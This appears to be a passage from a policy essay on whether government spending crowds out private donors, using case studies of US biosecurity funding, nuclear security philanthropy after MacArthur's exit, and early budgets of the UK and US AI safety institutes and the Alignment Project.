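Most of the crowding out among ordinary charities occurs because they cut their fundraising after receiving grants, and this effect is the least likely to apply to catastrophic risk groups. Andreoni and Payne excluded organisations that never reported any fundraising costs, because these could not be used to test whether grants reduce fundraising. That rule would also have excluded many catastrophic risk groups. It would be a mistake to apply the 75 per cent figure from American charities to groups that rely on a few programme officers.

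The Canadian figure for foundations and the laboratory figures for donors who pay no tax are better guides. They range from about 30 to 64 per cent, and they come from very different settings. On this evidence, professional donors probably withdraw some of their money, but far from all of it, when the state starts paying for the same work.

Crowding out depends, though, on public and private money funding the same work. In the laboratory, the foundation's money bought exactly the same books as the student's, and Canadian welfare charities use public and private money for much the same services. If only a tenth of a government's biosecurity budget funds the same work as a foundation's grants, a donor who withdraws 50 cents for each dollar of that tenth will withdraw only 5 cents for each dollar of the total budget. A researcher who used the total budget would find almost no crowding out, even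 though the donor had responded strongly to the relevant part.

The relative size of government and private funding also differs. The average charity in the American sample received $905,000 a year from governments and $787,000 from private donors. A 10 per cent increase in government funding would have been about $90,000. At 76 cents withdrawn for each extra government dollar, donors would have given about $69,000 less, a cut of 9 per cent. That calculation is reasonable for a modest change at a charity that receives similar amounts from both sources. It cannot be applied to a government that enters a field with ten times the money donors have ever spent on it, because nothing like that happened to the charities in the sample.

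Most of these studies also follow grants to organisations that already existed. A new government institute that does its own testing and hires its own staff is closer to what economists call direct expenditure. De Wit and Bekkers found that studies of direct expenditure were more likely to report crowding out than studies of subsidies to organisations, though the studies differ in other ways that might explain this pattern. Donors may be more likely to think the state has taken over the work when it opens an office than when it gives money to a group they already fund.

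If a field's dominant funder leaves, finding out whether public money drove it out requires looking at when it decided to leave, what reasons it gave, and where its money went next.

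## Biosecurity: what donors did as US biodefense spending grew

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which mainly supports science and technology, was the most prominent private funder of American biosecurity from 2000 to 2010, after which it stopped funding the field. Over the same decade, federal spending on defence against biological weapons rose from a little over $1 billion a year to more than $6 billion. Neither the timing nor the explanation given by Sloan's programme director fits crowding out well, although the overall pattern resembles it.

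### Sloan's ten years

Biosecurity had few private donors in the 1990s. In GiveWell's *Conversation with Tom Inglesby on October 2, 2013* (2013), Inglesby, who later ran Sloan's main grantee, said this was partly because funders interested in security saw biosecurity as a public health issue, while those interested in public health saw it as a security issue. He said people also thought it almost taboo to talk about biological attacks, and hoped that nobody would attempt one if nobody mentioned them.

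The Sloan Foundation says its programme cost $44.1 million. An early grant of $3.5 million went to a biodefense centre that D. A. Henderson, who had led the eradication of smallpox, founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1998. Henderson became President Bush's chief bioterrorism adviser after the attacks of 2001. Sloan's president says in *Ralph Gomory* (2004), a Government Executive profile of him, that many other people the foundation knew and supported took government posts.

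Sloan also paid for Interpol to train police forces in preventing bioterrorism, for work on air filtration in large buildings, and for the Fink report, in which a committee of the US National Academies discussed which biological experiments might be dangerous. Sloan helped develop Ready.gov, the Department of Homeland Security's public campaign on preparing for emergencies. Congress was giving the department large sums at the time, so this grant may have paid for something the government would have funded anyway.

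### The 2,000 per cent claim

Sloan says its programme drew so much attention to biological threats that federal biodefense funding rose by more than 2,000 per cent between 2000 and 2010. If that were right, a few million private dollars a year would have drawn in billions of public dollars.

A rise of 2,000 per cent, to 21 times the original level, is plausible by some counts. A reference book from ABC-CLIO cites a government report in which federal bioterrorism funding grew twentyfold between 1999 and 2004. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington, also counted military programmes, which were already large in 2001, and its figures show spending growing only about fivefold by 2004.

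| Fiscal year | Federal spending on bioweapons prevention and defence ($ million) | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,327 | |
| 2002 | 4,970 | +3,643 |
| 2003 | 5,604 | +634 |
| 2004 | 7,206 | +1,602 |

More than three-fifths of the rise came in fiscal year 2002, which began three weeks after the attacks of September 11. Around the same time, letters containing anthrax infected 22 people and killed five. In January 2002 Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists found that after 2004 spending stayed at roughly $6.5 billion a year, excluding a separate fund for buying vaccines and drugs. So spending rose after attacks had frightened Congress, and it stopped growing while Sloan was still making grants.

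Even researchers at Sloan's main grantee trace Presidents Bush and Obama's support for federal health security programmes to the 2001 attacks (Watson and Watson, 2017, *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*). *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a review of research at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, also attributes the growth of the government's biodefense research to the attacks.

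Sloan may still have affected how the government spent the money, because officials who suddenly have billions to spend need advice from people who know the subject. But Henderson was already famous and had worked in the federal government in the 1990s, so Bush might well have called on him anyway.

Even a very small effect would have justified the grants. If Sloan had been responsible for a thousandth of a $6.5 billion budget, that would have been $6.5 million a year, more than the $4.4 million a year it spent. These figures can't rule out an effect of that size, but the attacks caused nearly all of the 2,000 per cent increase.

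### Why Sloan and others left

Sloan kept funding biosecurity for about eight years after the largest federal budget increase, in 2002. If federal money had driven it out, one would expect it to have left in 2002 or 2003. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013), Olsiewski, the programme's director, explained that Sloan typically funds an area for ten years, apart from a few long-running programmes. Sloan funded biosecurity for ten years, so this practice explains the date of its exit better than the 2002 budget increase does, although Olsiewski was speaking for herself and not for the foundation.

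Public money could still have had some influence. Sloan makes exceptions to its rule, and trustees who thought the government had the problem under control would have had less reason to make one for biosecurity. In its account of the programme, Sloan praises it for establishing a "sustainable approach" to the field but gives no reason for ending it. *Preparing for Bioterrorism* (Gronvall 2012) is a book-length history of the programme, but it isn't an independent source on the programme or its end, because Gronvall worked for Sloan's main grantee, which published the book, and dedicated it to Gomory and Olsiewski.

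Some of Sloan's later grants went to closely related work, which a count of only its biosecurity programme would miss. Olsiewski said the foundation expanded its research on indoor microbes and started funding synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms and genes, including research on how people might misuse it. In 2013 Sloan was funding its old grantee's project on governing synthetic biology.

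The Carnegie Corporation of New York, another foundation, was also winding down its work to control biological weapons in early 2009, after spending over $11.5 million on it since 2000, according to its *Crafting Strategies to Control Biological Weapons*. Its first grants supported negotiations to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. When the United States refused to back the inspection plan in 2001, Carnegie turned to training scientists in security policy at five universities.

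Patricia Moore Nicholas, who managed Carnegie's biosecurity work, recalled that, given the size of the government's budget, "we sometimes wondered what our million-a-year contribution would accomplish". She thought Carnegie could train people and bring scientists together with security officials, and it kept doing so for several years after federal spending jumped. She said the relationships it had built were self-sustaining by the time it left.

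The Federation of American Scientists used Carnegie's money to create an online information centre on biosecurity. In early 2009 the CIA was considering paying for the whole project. This is some evidence of government interest, but agencies consider many projects that they never fund.

Olsiewski said that the MacArthur Foundation had also left biosecurity. The timing of several exits close together suggests a common cause, which could be federal biodefense spending. But the 2008 financial crisis had also shrunk many endowments, and Inglesby thought that governments and foundations had become less interested because there had been no high-profile biological attack since 2001.

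### What remained by 2012

GiveWell, from which Open Philanthropy grew, looked into biosecurity as a possible cause to fund in 2013. It cited an estimate that federal civilian biosecurity spending was about $5.6 billion in 2012. The only philanthropic programme it knew of that was dedicated to biosecurity, run by the Skoll Global Threats Fund, had spent about $1.5 million in 2011, or roughly one dollar for every 3,700 in the 2012 federal estimate.

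The comparison makes private giving look smaller than it was. The Rockefeller Foundation spent $21 million on disease surveillance networks between 2008 and 2011, more per year than Sloan had spent on biosecurity. The Gates Foundation also supported relevant work. Private giving almost disappeared around 2010 if only programmes dedicated to biosecurity count, but it may not have fallen much, or at all, if disease surveillance is included.

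Sloan and Carnegie together had given less than $6 million a year, while annual federal spending had risen by about $5 billion. Even if public money had caused both foundations to leave the field, each added federal dollar would have displaced only about a tenth of a cent of their giving.

Inglesby told GiveWell that the loss of foundation money was making researchers lose the ability to do independent work that might inform the government. He ran a centre that needed donors, so he had an interest in saying this. He also said that the budgets of federal agencies working on biosecurity had fallen by about half in five years, which is hard to reconcile with figures from his own staff. Sell and Watson (2013) put the proposed civilian biodefense budget for 2014 at $6.69 billion, more than the government had spent in 2012. He may have meant a narrower set of programmes.

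### A think tank that depended on government contracts

Henderson's centre stayed open after Sloan left. About 20 staff had moved from Johns Hopkins to the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) in 2003, after an offer that Russo's *Biodefense pioneers to start new Pittsburgh center* calls lucrative. UPMC provided core support, which the centre could spend as it saw fit. The Center for Biosecurity of UPMC's *Annual Report 2010-2011* (2011) says this money allowed the centre to be independent.

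Government agencies paid for much of the centre's other work. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, for example, asked it to study obstacles to developing new diagnostic tests. By 2013 the centre had 28 staff and about $6 million a year, mostly from UPMC, a hospital group, and three federal departments and agencies. The Center for Health Security's *2016 CHS Annual Report* (2016), published under the centre's new name, lists more federal funders, including the Food and Drug Administration and BARDA, which funds vaccine and drug development. Government and UPMC money had therefore kept Sloan's main grantee going, as people who favour handing work over to the state would hope.

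The centre then returned to Johns Hopkins and lost UPMC's core support. In January 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it $16 million over three years, the funder's largest biosecurity grant until then. Open Philanthropy argued in *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) that relying on government grants and contracts had limited the centre's independence and taken up its senior staff's time. It hoped the centre would make more candid recommendations if it took less government money.

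Open Philanthropy also thought that the centre had influenced policy less in recent years than around 2001. It blamed this partly on the contracts, and partly on a shortage of money and the government's declining interest in biosecurity. We can't tell from one think tank's history how much each cause mattered, because a government that had lost interest might have ignored even candid advice.

Open Philanthropy's grant gave the centre about $5.3 million a year, but the funder expected the centre's annual budget to rise by only about $2.7 million, from $5.3 million to $8 million. So about half of the grant would replace other income.

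| Planned use of the grant | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Freeing staff from projects they thought less important | 1.5 |
| Hiring new staff | 1.0–1.3 |
| Direct project costs | 1.2–1.5 |
| Replacing part of UPMC's core support | 1.3 |

The less important projects were presumably largely government contracts. Here the donor wanted private giving to displace some public money, which economists usually consider a drawback. The agencies may not have saved any money, because they could hire someone else to do the work.

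Open Philanthropy also replaced government funding that was expected to end. For five years, the Defense Department had funded a fellowship at the centre for people early in their biosecurity careers, but it did not plan to renew its support. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2016) describes a grant of $2.7 million to keep the fellowship running for three more years. It says the department's reasons were unrelated to the programme's quality.

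Jaime Yassif, the programme officer whose good opinion of the centre helped secure both grants, had been one of its fellows in 2012, so she was not entirely neutral. But the Pentagon had paid to train her, and she later helped steer private money into the field, which suggests a way for government funding to draw in philanthropy that the economic models leave out.

Open Philanthropy also gave $3.5 million in core support to a second university centre (Open Philanthropy, *Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security*, 2017). It then gave the Johns Hopkins centre another $20.2 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2019) and, in 2023, $10 million, also over three years. The amounts alone are not enough to determine whether the later grant was smaller because other funders had taken over some of the work.

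Open Philanthropy funded biosecurity despite the large federal budget, though the budget's size influenced what it funded. In 2013, GiveWell suspected that advocacy might do the most good, because the government was already spending so much. In 2017, Open Philanthropy justified its largest grant by citing a shortage of independent policy research and of work on global catastrophes.

### Private totals and the relevance share today

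The forum post that put private biosecurity giving at about $1 billion a year attributes roughly four-fifths of the money it found to the Wellcome Trust, the Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and CEPI, a vaccine partnership that governments also fund. Open Philanthropy gave about $30 million, which is only 3 per cent of the total but about three-quarters of the $40 million that the post counts as going towards worst-case risks.

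A reader of the post disputed that division, arguing that vaccine research and stronger health systems in poorer countries also reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. The author replied that these would help less against some deliberate threats, such as a pathogen that spread and killed unexpectedly fast, where prevention matters more. Open Philanthropy is a minor funder in a well-supported field if the reader is right, but if the author is right, it provides most of the relevant private money and the field would be in serious trouble if it left.

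The funding trend over the past twenty years also depends on the definition. Under the narrow one, private funding collapsed around 2010 and recovered when a new large donor arrived. It is now about seven times what Sloan and Carnegie gave combined, before adjusting for inflation.

Federal budget breakdowns give a rough idea of the relevance share, the fraction of public money that does the same work as a donor's.

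| What counts as relevant | Share of federal spending | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes solely for biodefense, 2012 | 9% | $478 million |
| Programmes solely for biodefense, proposed for 2014 | 12% | $835 million |
| Prevention of biological attacks, 2001–08 | Under 2% | Under about $130 million a year, if total spending is $6.5 billion |

The first two rows come from Sell and Watson's analyses and the third from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. None of them is the relevance share for a particular donor. A biodefense-only programme may buy vaccines that the donor would never have paid for, while a general health programme may fund some of the work the donor supports. The prevention figure is probably the closest match to Carnegie's grants, but it comes from a group that wanted more spending on prevention and had received money from Carnegie. The prevention figure also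 shouldn't count as support for Founders Pledge's similar figure of under 2 per cent, because that one measures relevance to the worst catastrophes, not spending on prevention.

Even 2 per cent of federal spending was about thirty times what Sloan gave in an average year. But the budget tables are little help in measuring federal support for independent policy research. Agencies paid Inglesby's centre for reports but chose many of the subjects, so a donor who wanted the centre to choose its own would have counted only part of that money as relevant.

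### Which view fits best

The biosecurity case fits best with the view that donors should stay and pay for what the state does not. Federal agencies spent billions of dollars a year between Sloan's exit and Open Philanthropy's first grants, but the centre still lacked enough money to choose its own work. Carnegie had also found useful work to do alongside a far larger public budget. However, the accounts of a funding gap come mostly from the centre and its new funder, which both had reasons to find one.

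The evidence gives less support to the view that government money draws in donors. Sloan and Carnegie began their funding before the federal expansion. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation did follow the new federal money, but the work it paid for included Gursky's *Progress and Peril*, a report from a project on how states and cities were using federal preparedness funds. The government might not have paid for that kind of scrutiny.

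This history doesn't rule out the prediction that donors leave once the government funds a field. The attacks of 2001 raised federal spending and also convinced people that bioterrorism was a real danger. The new spending may have pushed donors out while the fear of another attack kept them in, so Sloan's funding could have stayed steady for a decade despite strong crowding out. As the fear faded, donors might then have left because federal money made their grants seem unnecessary and they no longer had another reason to stay.

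A better test would need a biodefense budget that grew without an attack, or a country where an attack alarmed donors but government spending rose little. It would also need more donors, because the apparent result in the United States depends heavily on when one foundation started and stopped funding. If Sloan had started in 1993, its ten years of funding would have ended in 2003, just after the federal budget jumped, and its exit would have looked like a clear case of crowding out.

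## Nuclear security: donors beside a large permanent state budget

The US government was already spending heavily on nuclear weapons, and on preventing their spread, when the MacArthur Foundation set up its nuclear programme in 1984. Nuclear security therefore doesn't allow a comparison of philanthropy before and after public funding began. But it can show whether donors will keep giving for decades in a field where the state is the dominant funder, and whether the state fills the gap when they leave.

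### What each side pays for

Toma estimates that private donors gave about $47 million a year for nuclear issues, using data for 2014 to 2020 from the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of foundations. She contrasts this with $63.4 billion a year from the US government. That is the annual average of the Congressional Budget Office's projected cost of nuclear forces for 2021 to 2030, so it covers warheads and the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. Such spending does not replace the work of groups that want fewer nuclear weapons and, if anything, gives them more to do.

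A fairer comparison is with the nonproliferation budget of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that also maintains American warheads. In recent years Congress has set that budget at roughly $2.5 billion a year, about 53 times what donors gave.

| Source of money | Rough amount a year | What it mainly buys |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear forces | $63 billion | Warheads, missiles, submarines and bombers |
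| US nonproliferation budget | $2.5 billion | Removing and guarding weapons-usable material, detecting smuggling, research on monitoring |
| Private donors | $47 million | Policy research, training, advocacy, unofficial talks |

According to Coefficient Giving's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, most foundation money goes to policy research and graduate education in the United States, and some pays for advocacy and for meetings between analysts and officials from different countries. This work has little in common with government projects such as removing uranium from research reactors. But even a small overlap would matter. If 2 per cent of the nonproliferation budget went to the kind of work donors fund, that would be $50 million, slightly more than all private giving. Some overlap exists, since government laboratories and foundation-funded researchers both study how to verify arms treaties.

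Private giving is also less steady than the average suggests. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question citing a database of peace and security grants, gives totals of $83.7 million for 2018, $49.8 million for 2019, $33.5 million for 2020 and $27.2 million for 2021. Foundations may report grants late, which would make the last figures too low. Even so, most of the decline came before MacArthur announced it was leaving the field.

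### Many donors, then few

*Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a count of foundations making grants in international security by Mitchel Wallerstein, then a vice president at MacArthur. There were 75 in 1984, 55 by 1988 and 25 by 1994.

The number of donors peaked in the middle of Reagan's military build-up, so a huge state budget did not keep them out. Many left as the Cold War ended. Some thought arms control had stalled, and attention moved to terrorism and civil wars. The US government began paying to secure Soviet weapons in 1991, which could have persuaded a few donors they were no longer needed, but 20 of the 75 had already left by 1988.

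The remaining donors still gave a lot. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Making Philanthropy Safe for the World*, which is hostile to their aims, lists security programmes worth $27.5 million at MacArthur and $13.2 million at the Carnegie Corporation in 1997, and $13.9 million at the W. Alton Jones Foundation in 1998. These programmes covered other issues besides nuclear weapons, but together they were worth more than the whole nuclear field received in an average year from 2014 to 2020, even before adjusting for inflation.

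### The origins of the Nunn-Lugar Act

The best-known case of private money drawing in public money dates from 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up with nuclear weapons in several of its republics. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Carnegie and MacArthur funded a task force on preventing proliferation, whose members included Ash Carter, a Harvard physicist who later became defence secretary. Carter and others wrote *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a report on controlling the Soviet arsenal during the breakup. Shortly before it came out, Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators.

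Later that year the two senators introduced a bill that Carter had helped draft. The Nunn-Lugar Act provided hundreds of millions of dollars to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons through what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme.

Open Philanthropy also credits Carnegie and MacArthur with funding earlier research at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on "cooperative security", an approach in which rival states reduce nuclear dangers together. According to conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2014), Carl Robichaud, who then worked on Carnegie's nuclear grants, said the programme began outside government, largely on the basis of research and pilot projects that MacArthur, Carnegie and the Ford Foundation had funded.

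This sequence is good evidence that the grants shaped the Act, but not that Congress would have done nothing without them. The danger was obvious from the news after the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991. That autumn Nunn and Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had already tried to move up to $1 billion from the defence budget to help the Soviet Union. They dropped the plan in November because too few of their colleagues supported it. The idea already had a powerful sponsor in Nunn, but he lacked votes. The report probably helped most by letting senators who disliked foreign aid defend the spending as protection for Americans. The Senate passed the smaller Nunn-Lugar plan within weeks.

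As with Sloan's biosecurity programme, even a very small effect would have justified the grants. Suppose the research cost $2 million, the programme was worth $400 million in its first year, and a public dollar spent there did as much good as a private dollar spent elsewhere. Raising the Act's chance of passing by half a percentage point would then have justified the research's cost.

The foundations' own claims are sometimes much larger. In the MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, a former director of its security programme links the ideas behind Nunn-Lugar to a fall in warheads from 68,000 to about 12,700. Those look like worldwide totals, and the United States retired most of its own warheads without Nunn-Lugar's help. Arms Control Wonk's *The Gift of Giving* (2012) contends that nearly every big success in arms control began with grant-funded outsiders,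 because officials are too busy to act as their own think tanks. Its author discloses his conflicts of interest. Wallerstein had less reason to play down philanthropy, yet he observed that many analysts thought private support had probably done little to end the Cold War. The end of the Cold War was a far bigger event than the passage of one law, so his remark counts only against the broadest claims.

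The effect of private money is clearer in a smaller case. The Foreign Service Journal (2007) describes how an American effort to remove highly enriched uranium from a reactor site in Serbia stalled because officials had no legal authority to cover some of the costs. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit funded largely by the media owner Ted Turner and the investor Warren Buffett, paid $5 million. The government already had the money and wanted the uranium out, so we know fairly well what the grant changed. The case also prompted changes in law and policy that helped with later removals from other countries. In 2006 the Initiative offered $50 million to start an international bank of nuclear fuel, on condition that governments added $100 million, which they eventually did.

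### Why Hewlett and MacArthur left

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation began funding nuclear security when the government seemed ready to act. In 2007 four elder statesmen, including Nunn, called for a world without nuclear weapons, and Barack Obama then made nuclear security a priority. Hewlett thought it could win policy changes quickly. ORS Impact's 2015 evaluation, *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative*, counts 128 grants worth $24.7 million between 2008 and 2014. Hewlett followed the government into the field because of its attention to the issue, not its spending.

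Hewlett had always meant the initiative to be temporary, but had not said at the start when it would end. Other funders understood that it wanted to pursue other priorities, but they found the exit abrupt and felt that Hewlett should have consulted them. ORS Impact does not suggest that Hewlett left because public money had made its grants unnecessary. Many grantees said Hewlett had been one of the few nuclear funders to provide core support, which let them change course when a political opportunity appeared.

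MacArthur's exit mattered much more, because the foundation had made nearly 2,000 nuclear grants worth roughly $550 million since 1984. From 2015 it concentrated on a "big bet", a time-limited attempt to end production of weapons-usable highly enriched uranium and plutonium and eliminate existing stocks. ORS Impact's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020) reports $100.8 million in grants to 88 organisations in under six years.

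The evaluators found some progress. For example, grantees had contributed to closing a plutonium facility in South Carolina and to a decision to fund research on fueling American submarines with uranium unsuitable for weapons. But the evaluators saw no evidence that the international system of treaties and norms was becoming stable enough for the strategy's longer-term aims. They blamed this mainly on politics, including the Trump administration's doubts about multilateral agreements, and partly on how little outside groups can do when officials don't want their advice.

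MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to end its nuclear grantmaking, announced the decision in 2021 and stopped making the grants in 2023. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* quotes Valerie Chang, who headed the programme, as saying that the evidence did not offer a "line of sight" to the programme's goal. This better explains why MacArthur gave up its bet on uranium and plutonium than why it left the field, since it could have funded other nuclear work. MacArthur also had a new president, and the previous director of the nuclear programme had left to run another funder. These changes may have influenced the decision as much as the evaluation did.

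Neither foundation cited new government money as a reason for leaving, and neither left after a sudden jump in public spending like the biodefense increase of 2002. But government policy did affect MacArthur's decision. Research on a new treaty is worth less when the president distrusts treaties. According to the evaluators, the government became a less useful partner after 2016 (a fall in *m* in the earlier formula), so MacArthur's grants would have lost value even if the government had taken on no more of the donors' work.

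### The gap after MacArthur

Toma estimated the gap at $5 million a year. She took MacArthur's average of $15 million a year and subtracted the $10 million a year that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, expected to give through a new nuclear programme. The 2020 evaluation implies that MacArthur had recently been giving closer to $17.5 million a year, which would make the gap about $7.5 million.

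In April 2025 Carnegie, Longview, Founders Pledge, the peacebuilding group PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor committed up to $10.2 million over two years to a joint effort, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). This is up to about $5 million a year, but it may not have closed the gap, because Carnegie, which promised up to $4 million of the total, was already a major funder of the field, and Toma had already counted Longview's giving. Carnegie said at the time that support for nuclear research and for training new experts had dwindled.

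Robichaud, who had by then moved to Longview, was more hopeful. He told Axios, in *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025), that people might look back on this as the moment the field revived. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that the consortium received nearly 500 applications and funded 12, for $5.44 million. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the promising proposals at over $68 million. Longview is raising money, so it has a reason to call proposals promising. But even if only a quarter of that sum deserved support, about two-thirds of the deserving work would have gone unfunded in that round.

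All 12 awards pay for specific projects, such as modelling how a nuclear conflict might escalate in space. A think tank that lost MacArthur's money needs to pay rent and permanent staff, and a project grant covers only part of that. Carnegie's separate awards of $3.2 million in October 2025 also funded projects, according to its *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025).

MacArthur had tried to ease its exit with a final $30 million, including $12.8 million of flexible support for ten organisations it considered essential to the field. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reported that nearly half of the ten had found some replacement money, but most still worried about carrying on as before. A couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis, while a couple were confident. Some grantees in another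 part of the programme said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. MacArthur was closing other programmes at around the same time, and grantees told Inside Philanthropy that the nuclear field had the most acute problems (*MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*).

Losing a grant does not always leave the world worse off. Toma thinks some nuclear groups should merge or close, and that funders sometimes give a favourite grantee just enough to survive, out of habit or ego. Persbo and Seyle, who work for PAX sapiens, complain that few new ideas or people were entering the field. Some of the missing money may therefore reflect donors' reasonable doubts about the work.

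Governments do not appear to have replaced the core support. Persbo and Seyle write that after W. Alton Jones and Ford withdrew in the 2000s, many groups turned to governments for money, but that funding also shrank over time. The 2024 evaluation does not identify who gave MacArthur's grantees their replacement money, so some of it could have been public. But there is no sign that any agency tried to fill the gap. Toma's $5 million would have been only 0.2 per cent of the American nonproliferation budget, so lack of money was hardly the obstacle. A more likely obstacle is that agencies struggle to give unrestricted grants or to fund their own critics.

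### What the history means for the three views

The MacArthur Foundation funded nuclear security for four decades alongside a far larger state budget, which is evidence against a simple rule that donors leave once the state pays. But grant records can't show how many foundations stayed away because their boards assumed the government had nuclear weapons under control, since those foundations never made a first grant. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger* reports that less than 1 per cent of one year's peace and security funding went to nuclear issues. Crowding out could be part of the reason, but so could the decline in fear of nuclear war since the 1980s.

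Hewlett responded to political interest in nuclear security, which gives some support to the view that donors follow the state into a field. Private money came before government money in the Serbian case, the fuel bank and much of the research behind Nunn-Lugar. These three cases support giving early to show a government what it could do, but they provide little evidence on whether public spending attracts donors.

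The history best fits the view that donors should stay and pay for what the state does not. But MacArthur's last strategy shows that, besides finding a gap, a foundation needs some prospect that officials will use the work, and that prospect can disappear after one election.

MacArthur's exit is also a rough test of reverse crowding out. If agencies had been spending less on independent policy research because foundations paid for it, they would probably have spent more once the largest foundation stopped. They don't seem to have done so, which suggests that MacArthur's grants added to total funding rather than just saving the government money. The clearest response came from other private donors. Longview and Founders Pledge, which both look for neglected causes, put more money into nuclear work as MacArthur was leaving, which broadly fits the argument from neglectedness.

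## AI safety: what donors have done since governments founded institutes

The US government spends about fifty times as much on nuclear nonproliferation as private donors give to the whole nuclear field. In AI safety, private donors probably give several times what the British and American governments spend on their institutes, so public money has had little chance to make donors redundant. But donors have already had to decide whether to pay into government programmes and how to respond when governments hire from the same small pool of researchers.

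### Public and private budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute had £66 million for the financial year 2025/26. Its parent ministry, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £60 million (about $80 million) a year from then until 2029/30, to "maintain current operations". In October 2026, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute but did not say how many years the money has to last (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If it covers the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year.

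The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The wording behind that figure, quoted by the federal spending tracker Federal Budget IQ, shows that Congress wanted at least $55 million to go to AI work at the center's parent agency, with "up to" $10 million for the center.

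A bill in the House of Representatives would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment because he thought nobody could yet know the right figure. In November 2026, the fiscal 2027 spending bill was still a draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026).

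Private totals are much less certain. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving wrote that philanthropy for reducing climate risks was roughly $9–15 billion in 2023, about twenty times the 2024 total for AI safety. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety, but the total depends heavily on what one counts. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts Coefficient Giving's 2024 grants for technical alignment and oversight at only about $12 million, while Coefficient Giving's own staff count about $40 million for the broader category of technical safety.

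| Money | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2025/26 | £66 million (about $88 million) |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 2026 | $10 million |
| All private giving to AI safety (implied by the climate comparison) | 2024 | $450–750 million |
| Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants | 2024 | About $40 million |
| Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants | 2025 | Over $140 million |

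Private giving has almost certainly risen since governments founded the first institutes in 2023. By common estimates, Coefficient Giving supplied more than half of the field's philanthropic money, and its commitments to AI safety more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. If those figures are right, the total would have risen even if every other donor had stopped giving.

The rise doesn't show that public money drew donors in, because there are other explanations. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and describes its recent growth as "playing catch-up". Its technical safety team tripled in a year, and its grants grew at nearly the same rate. This suggests that a shortage of people to assess proposals had limited its giving more than anything governments did.

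The starting point was also unusually low because the FTX Future Fund, which had quickly become one of the field's larger donors, disappeared when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022. Accidents, like AI progress, can also prompt officials and donors to spend more at the same time. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the extra money of October 2026 in the context of growing concern about security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

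Government interest may still have helped attract donors. Coefficient Giving says that AI progress has increased the political appetite for AI safety advocacy, which has led to promising new projects for donors to fund. Similarly, officials' attention, rather than their spending, influenced Hewlett's entry into nuclear security.

Growth this fast could also hide a lot of crowding out. The two institutes' budgets in the table total about $98 million. If donors had withdrawn that entire amount, private giving in 2024 would have fallen by between 13 and 22 per cent. The increase in Coefficient Giving's technical grants the following year would have been enough to hide the drop.

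### The Alignment Project

The UK institute runs the Alignment Project, which pools public and private money to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend. It began on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each. Amazon Web Services also offered up to £5 million in computing credits, but it is unclear from the announcement whether the £15 million includes them.

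By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If the grants used the whole fund, they averaged about £450,000 each.

| Kind of funder | At the launch in July 2025 | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
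| Governments and public research bodies | UK AI Security Institute, Canadian AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
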